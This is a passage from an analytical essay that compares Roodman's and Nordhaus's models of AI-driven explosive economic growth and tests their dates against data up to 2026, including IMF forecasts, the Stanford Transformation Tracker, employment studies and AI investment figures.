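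The main alternative to Roodman's model is that history consists of separate growth modes. Robin Hanson's model from 2000 sums several exponential processes, each with its own doubling time, which appear in turn as foraging, farming and industry. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed both Roodman's and Davidson's work, proposed a single slow step up in growth between about 1500 and 1900. The high percentiles for 1820, 1870 and 1913 fit these views better than they fit Roodman's.

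Davidson's best evidence for the feedback loop comes from Kremer, who compared five regions that were cut off from each other for some ten thousand years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their technological levels in 1500 ranked in the same order as their initial populations. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 120, but five regions is a small sample, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

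Growth could accelerate again even if it has come in separate modes, and Hanson himself projects a new mode in which output doubles in a matter of days. But separate modes leave no basis for extrapolating a curve, because two or three past transitions are far too few to predict when the next will come.

### Steady growth in the richest countries

Growth in world output combines growth at the technological frontier with catch-up by poorer countries. Davidson finds little sign that frontier growth has accelerated since about 1900, a period in which the leading economies grew ten- to fifteenfold. This finding is a bigger problem for Roodman's model than the slowdown in world growth since 1970.

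The equation infers growth from the size of the economy and ignores how fast it has recently been growing. Under the rule for dating the explosion, with B at 0.55, an explosion in 2047, 28 years after 2019, requires the economy to have been growing about 6.5% a year in 2019. Davidson reports that the model's median growth rate for 2020 was 7%, when the world had recently been growing at about 3%. At 3%, the same rule gives an explosion around 2080. Davidson built a variant that ties future growth to recent growth, and its median year for growth to pass 30% is 2082, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870. I see no reason to prefer 2047 to the later date, even on purely statistical grounds.

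Roodman replies that steady growth is the harder thing to explain. The most natural theory is that it comes from steady population growth, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept rising at about the same pace. Davidson thinks growth stopped accelerating because birth rates fell. If so, the century of steady growth is evidence against Roodman's extrapolation but not against the argument about AI, which predicts no acceleration until machines can replace workers.

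### Ideas are getting harder to find

The parameter β in the inequality above already accounts for this objection. The estimate of one third means that research effort has to grow about three times as fast as technology. Trammell and Korinek point out that, with this requirement, growth would not explode if machines took over research but not production.

They still expect a burst of progress in that case. They calculate that with AI software as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling every ten months. A temporary burst could become permanent if it produced machines that could do the remaining work.

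Returns also vary by field. In semiconductors λ/β is estimated at about 5, and a 2025 review by Eth and Davidson implies a value above 1 for AI software. These figures would allow an explosion from automated research alone, but they are calculated as if all progress came from research within the field. The true returns are lower if chip designers also relied on advances elsewhere, or AI researchers on ever more computing power. Research may also need information that only real economic activity generates, in which case the rest of the economy would limit how fast even millions of brilliant virtual researchers could make progress.

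Incentives are another difficulty. A company invests in an innovation because it expects to profit until someone produces a better one. If improvements arrive ever faster, the time it has to profit shrinks, and the company may stop investing before growth can explode, even if there are unlimited researchers.

### Tasks that resist automation

Davidson illustrates this objection with a cheese sandwich. Machines that make bread and cheese instantly won't speed up sandwich production much if a person still has to put the sandwich together. Similarly, further progress in farming now adds little to growth.

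How much this matters depends on how much work only people can do. Suppose such tasks account for 10% of spending, their output stays fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else is 0.5. Even if everything else became free and unlimited, total output could rise at most tenfold, which would take about nine years at 30% annual growth. If these tasks accounted for 1% of spending, output could rise at most a hundredfold, and growth at that rate could last about eighteen years.

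Davidson's main reply is that a bottleneck would rule out the infinite output in Roodman's model but not necessarily a period of explosive growth. He adds that firms would have enormous incentives to automate the remaining tasks or reorganise work to avoid them. Trammell and Korinek argue that people have a finite set of abilities, so machines that matched all of those abilities could also do any new job a person could learn. They expect some demand for human work to survive, for example in childcare, sport and religion, where customers may care who does it.

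These replies are persuasive about the effects of full automation, but much less so about whether an economy will achieve it. Trammell and Korinek warn that counting how many of today's tasks AI can perform may greatly understate how far away full automation is, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing. Davidson also lists obstacles outside the workplace, including regulation, the supply of materials and experiments that take a fixed amount of time. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth, but says he has spent very little time on the question.

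## The two approaches compared, with data up to 2026

Nordhaus and Roodman both describe economies whose growth keeps accelerating, but for different reasons. In Nordhaus's model, growth rises because steadily improving computers take over a growing share of production. In Roodman's, it rises because a larger economy innovates more, and the equation does not separate computers from any other technology.

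Either mechanism could operate without the other. If computers began to replace workers easily while technology kept improving at its present pace, growth would accelerate as Nordhaus describes, even without Roodman's scale effect. If instead the feedback from output to ideas were strong but the elasticity of substitution were exactly 1, as Roodman assumes in the version of his model with several inputs, output would go to infinity while the capital share stayed constant. The test from which Nordhaus gets his date of 2100 would not detect this.

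Nordhaus and Roodman examine different mechanisms, so neither result refutes the other. Nordhaus found that information capital was not replacing US labour fast enough for a singularity this century, but this is little evidence on whether large economies innovate faster than small ones. Roodman's fit to twelve thousand years of output is likewise little evidence on the elasticity of substitution. Both mechanisms must eventually make output and output per worker grow faster, however, so a long period without such acceleration would be evidence against both.

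### The dates on a common scale

In Roodman's model, the number of years left until output becomes infinite is 1 ÷ (B × growth rate). With B at 0.55, about nine years remain when growth reaches Nordhaus's 20% threshold, so a path that explodes in 2047 would reach 20% growth in about 2038.

This arithmetic is approximate and ignores shocks and depreciation, but the error seems to be small. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by one of Roodman's colleagues, the full model gives a 50% chance of 30% growth by 2043. The rule gives 2041.

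The starting growth rate matters far more. Roodman notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which works out at 3.65% a year. His fitted equation implies much faster growth in 2019. If we restart it that year at 3.65%, the explosion is 50 years away instead of 28.

| Basis for the date | Growth passes 20% | Output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's fitted median | about 2038 | 2047 |
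| Same constants, with output updated to 2026 | about 2042 | about 2051 |
| Restarted in 2019 from average growth of 3.65% | about 2060 | about 2069 |
| Restarted in 2026 from growth of 3.1% | about 2076 | about 2085 |
| Nordhaus's trend in the capital share | about 2100 | never |

The second row keeps Roodman's constants and changes only the size of the economy. The third and fourth rows keep B but set the other constant, s, from recent growth. So most of the gap between 2038 and 2100 comes from whether we use the growth rate that Roodman's equation implies or the one that statisticians have measured, not from the choice between substitution and feedback.

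The restarted dates also have a weakness, because they are informative only if growth begins to rise. If an economy grew 3.1% every year, this rule would always put the explosion about 59 years away, so the predicted date would never arrive.

### World growth since 2019

For an explosion to occur in 2047, the world economy would have to be growing about 8.7% a year in 2026. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast in October that it would grow 3.1%, which ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) calls "still sluggish".

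The shortfall has built up over several years. The IMF's April *Statistical Appendix* (2026) shows world output falling 2.7% in 2020, rising 6.7% in 2021 and then growing 3.3% to 3.8% a year through 2025. If growth in 2026 matches the October forecast, output that year will be about 23% above its 2019 level. On the path to a 2047 explosion, it would be 69% above the 2019 level.

Roodman's model allows for shocks, and this period had two large ones, the pandemic and the war in the Middle East. Neither accounts for much of the gap. If output had grown at an ordinary 3.4% in both 2020 and 2021, it would still be only about 26% above its 2019 level. *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%* (耿 and 刘, Xinhua, 2026) reports the IMF's estimate that disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz could take 0.9 percentage points off growth in 2026. Adding this back to the 3.1% forecast gives 4.0%, less than half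 of what the equation requires.

Seven years is a short test of a model fitted to millennia of data. But the model also missed in the same direction between 2000 and 2019, and the growth rate it requires keeps rising. It would require about 11% in 2031, a year for which the IMF projected 3.1%. If the IMF's projection is close to right, the 2047 date will be untenable well before 2047, whether or not growth depends on scale.

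### Nordhaus's list, brought up to date

In 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab introduced the Transformation Tracker, a successor to Nordhaus's tests. It follows twelve US data series and rates each one for evidence of explosive growth driven by AI. It keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital.

The lab dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It dropped unmeasured productivity growth because this growth is missing from the accounts and nobody regularly publishes a figure for it. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because, as already noted, a singularity would eventually make the ratio fall. The lab adds that the ratio might rise first, if some kinds of capital accumulate before automation raises output much.

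The additions include output growth, real interest rates, energy use and a measure called the network-adjusted private capital share. When someone spends a dollar on electronics, some of it pays the assembler's workers, some pays for the assembler's machines, and the rest goes to suppliers, who divide it in the same way. The measure adds up what goes to capital along the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines with no human labour at any stage. This covers the case that Trammell and Korinek raised against Nordhaus's test, in which machine-making becomes fully automated while the capital share of the whole economy barely moves.

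To rate a series, the lab fits a straight-line trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and simulates how it might have moved by chance after 2019. It compares the latest year's average with the simulations. A value above 95% of them is strong evidence, a value between the 80th and 95th percentiles is mild evidence, and a value at or below the 20th is contradictory. The simulations are centred on the trend's level in 2010 and do not follow the trend forward, so a series that was already rising before 2019 and has simply kept rising can count as strong evidence.

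The reading of 1 July 2026 was as follows.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong (2) | Capital share; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral (6) | Output growth; TFP growth; labour productivity growth; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; its maximum across industries; energy consumption |

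By construction, a series that has only fluctuated around its 2010 level has a one in five chance of a mild or strong rating. Two or three of the twelve series would therefore receive one by luck. Six did, which seems more than luck would explain, but both strong ratings went to series that the lab describes as continuing their historical upward trend. Those ratings are good evidence that a long-running shift towards capital has continued, but they do little to show that AI has changed its pace. The rise in the share of information-processing equipment is also only a recovery, since the share fell from 2000 to 2015 and has now returned to its level of the early 2000s.

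Output growth and both productivity series are neutral, though they must accelerate under either Nordhaus's mechanism or Roodman's. The network-adjusted share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign that computer production is ceasing to depend on labour. Nordhaus found the same overall pattern, with shares rising but productivity not, in data that ended more than a decade earlier.

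The tally changed little from the previous reading. In May it was two strong, three mild and seven neutral, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The lab rated real interest rates neutral in an earlier version of the tracker and had moved them to mild by July.

Payroll records are more direct evidence of whether AI is replacing labour. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses data on 25,000 US firms to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has shrunk 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, with no clear pattern in those where people use it as a collaborator.

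Early substitution might look like this, but such young workers made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample. Across all ages, the most exposed occupations are still growing by 1.1% a year. The cause is also disputed, since Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark but no connection with whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

### Does Nordhaus's result override Roodman's?

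When Nordhaus's article came out in 2021, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed how it should affect forecasts of AI. Their thread, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, is brief but covers most of the main issues.

One commenter sorted the tests into two kinds of evidence. Productivity growth, which a singularity is supposed to accelerate, is not speeding up, and the trends in capital are compatible only with a singularity a century or more away. On economic outside-view arguments alone, this commenter would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but still saw a meaningful chance of one soon. Another participant thought Nordhaus would probably put the chance by 2100 no higher than about 10%. The tests can't be used to choose between these estimates, because they project a date from a trend without estimating the probability that the trend will break.

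The first commenter denied that this amounted to rejecting Roodman's projection in favour of a more detailed and trustworthy paper, and gave two reasons for doubting 2047 that did not depend on Nordhaus. First, periods of fast acceleration tend to follow one another, as do periods of stagnation, and Roodman leaves this out to keep his model tractable. After some forty years of relative stagnation, the commenter expected a delay of at least 20 to 40 years. Second, past acceleration may have depended on population growth, which no longer responds to output in the same way.

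A delay of that size would move the explosion to between 2067 and 2087, close to the restarted dates in the table above. The agreement suggests the correction is about the right size, but it isn't independent confirmation because both calculations adjust for the same slow growth.

Max Daniel, another participant, disputed the premise that Nordhaus's model is the more detailed one. He argued that Roodman models randomness explicitly, while Nordhaus makes more assumptions about the inputs to production and how they combine. The first commenter agreed, adding that Nordhaus relies on a small amount of fairly short-term data. Daniel's distinction seems right. Nordhaus's model deserves more weight if AI resembles the capital in it, because its assumptions then help predict where a change should appear first. If AI doesn't resemble that capital, the assumptions are a hindrance and Roodman's model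 deserves more weight.

### Would the tests give early warning?

Nordhaus offered his tests as a source of early warning. A commenter in an online discussion of his paper objected that they could not provide any if the singularity comes from machines that improve themselves once they cross some threshold of ability. Economic data from before the threshold would then contain no sign of the singularity, and growth would change only after it had happened.

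Both models are smooth, so there would be time to see a singularity coming. Nordhaus is right about this within his own model, because the capital share takes decades to reach the level at which growth passes 20% a year. In Roodman's model, growth passes 5% a year about 27 years before it passes 20%.

How much warning a rising capital share gives depends on how fast machines improve. If effective capital per worker doubled every year, the rise would take 13 years instead of 79 at an elasticity of 1.25, and about five instead of 32 at an elasticity of 2. Some quantities in AI already grow faster. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* puts growth in the computing power used to train a model at about fourfold a year since 2010. That computing power is a tiny part of the economy's capital and isn't the same as useful work, so the figure can't go directly into Nordhaus's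 formula. But it does show that a warning of decades depends on machines improving at roughly the 10% a year he assumed.

A threshold could also change the elasticity. Machines that replace workers poorly might replace them well after some further advance, and the old estimates, though correct, would not have predicted the change. The objection is therefore strong against using the tests to rule out a sudden start, but weaker against using them to detect a process already under way, because even a sudden advance in software would take time to reach factories, hospitals and building sites.

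Some economists are not waiting for the indicators to change. On 13 July 2026, twelve days after the tracker's reading, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement whose signatories include sixteen Nobel laureates. It warns that AI could drive a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution on a vastly shorter timeline. One of its organisers, Erik Brynjolfsson, directs the lab that publishes the tracker. The statement is consistent with the tracker's neutral readings, because someone who thinks the indicators may give little warning has good reason to prepare before they change.

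### Signals that might come sooner

Productivity is a late signal. The White House points out that many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from investments in technology that firms made in the 1970s and 1980s. It recommends watching spending on AI research and the output of AI firms instead. Financial markets might react even earlier, because investors act on what they expect.

Interest rates are one possible test of whether investors expect explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. Rates also rise as capital becomes more productive. By this reasoning, low real interest rates would show that investors do not expect such growth.

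Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, give a reason to doubt that inference. In their model, AI raises expected long-term growth to about 7% a year, but the risk-free interest rate rises only about half a percentage point. The growth is so uncertain that people also want safe assets, and this demand holds the rate down. The same uncertainty raises the extra return investors require on shares by about three points. A half-point rise in the interest rate would be easy to miss among the effects of government borrowing and monetary policy, so the tracker's mild rating for interest rates is hard to interpret in either direction.

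Wachter and Wachter's main evidence is investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capital in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to spend $755 billion in 2026. They assume that the firms expect at least to break even on the last dollar spent. On that assumption, AI would have to become about 2.7 times as productive as before the boom to justify the spending planned through 2027. That increase alone would add five percentage points to US GDP by 2030.

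To get beyond this, they assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. In the most favourable case, which they call the singularity, by 2030 AI adds 58 percentage points to GDP according to their abstract, or about 40 according to their introduction. Even 58 points spread over four years is an extra 12% a year, which is below Nordhaus's threshold, though a single year could exceed it. The 50% is an assumption that represents maximal uncertainty about whether further jumps will come.

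Their model also shows how Nordhaus's capital-share test could miss a boom. Both of its sectors, AI and everything else, have Cobb-Douglas production functions with the same capital share, so GDP could rise by half while the national capital share hardly changed.

The weakness of investment as evidence is that it reflects what firms believe, and firms can all be wrong at once. Wachter and Wachter compare AI spending, at 2.4% of US GDP in 2026, with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which peaked at about 1.5% and ended in a crash. The White House cites a larger precedent, railway investment, which was 2.6% of US GDP in 1854. Railways transformed the economy, but growth never came close to 20% a year.

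Investment also raises GDP as soon as building starts, before AI has made anything else more productive. The White House calculates that AI-related investment added to GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI spending accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth over the year to the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 0.4 percentage points. Both figures measure spending on building and equipping data centres, so they would be the same even if the investment later proved worthless.

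The White House has collected forecasts of how much AI will add to GDP over ten years once firms are using it. They range from about 1% to 45%, and even 45% over a decade is less than 4% a year. All of these forecasts assume that AI replaces human labour only partially. If AI could do every human task, the economy would grow 45% every year, according to an estimate by Robin Hanson that the White House cites.

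The feedback that Nordhaus set aside should appear first in AI research. If AI systems speed up the work of improving AI, the change should be measurable inside AI companies well before it affects national output. This signal is less certain than output growth, however, because Trammell and Korinek's condition implies that automating research may bring only a temporary burst of progress unless machines also take over production. Faster AI research could therefore come years before 20% growth, or happen without it.
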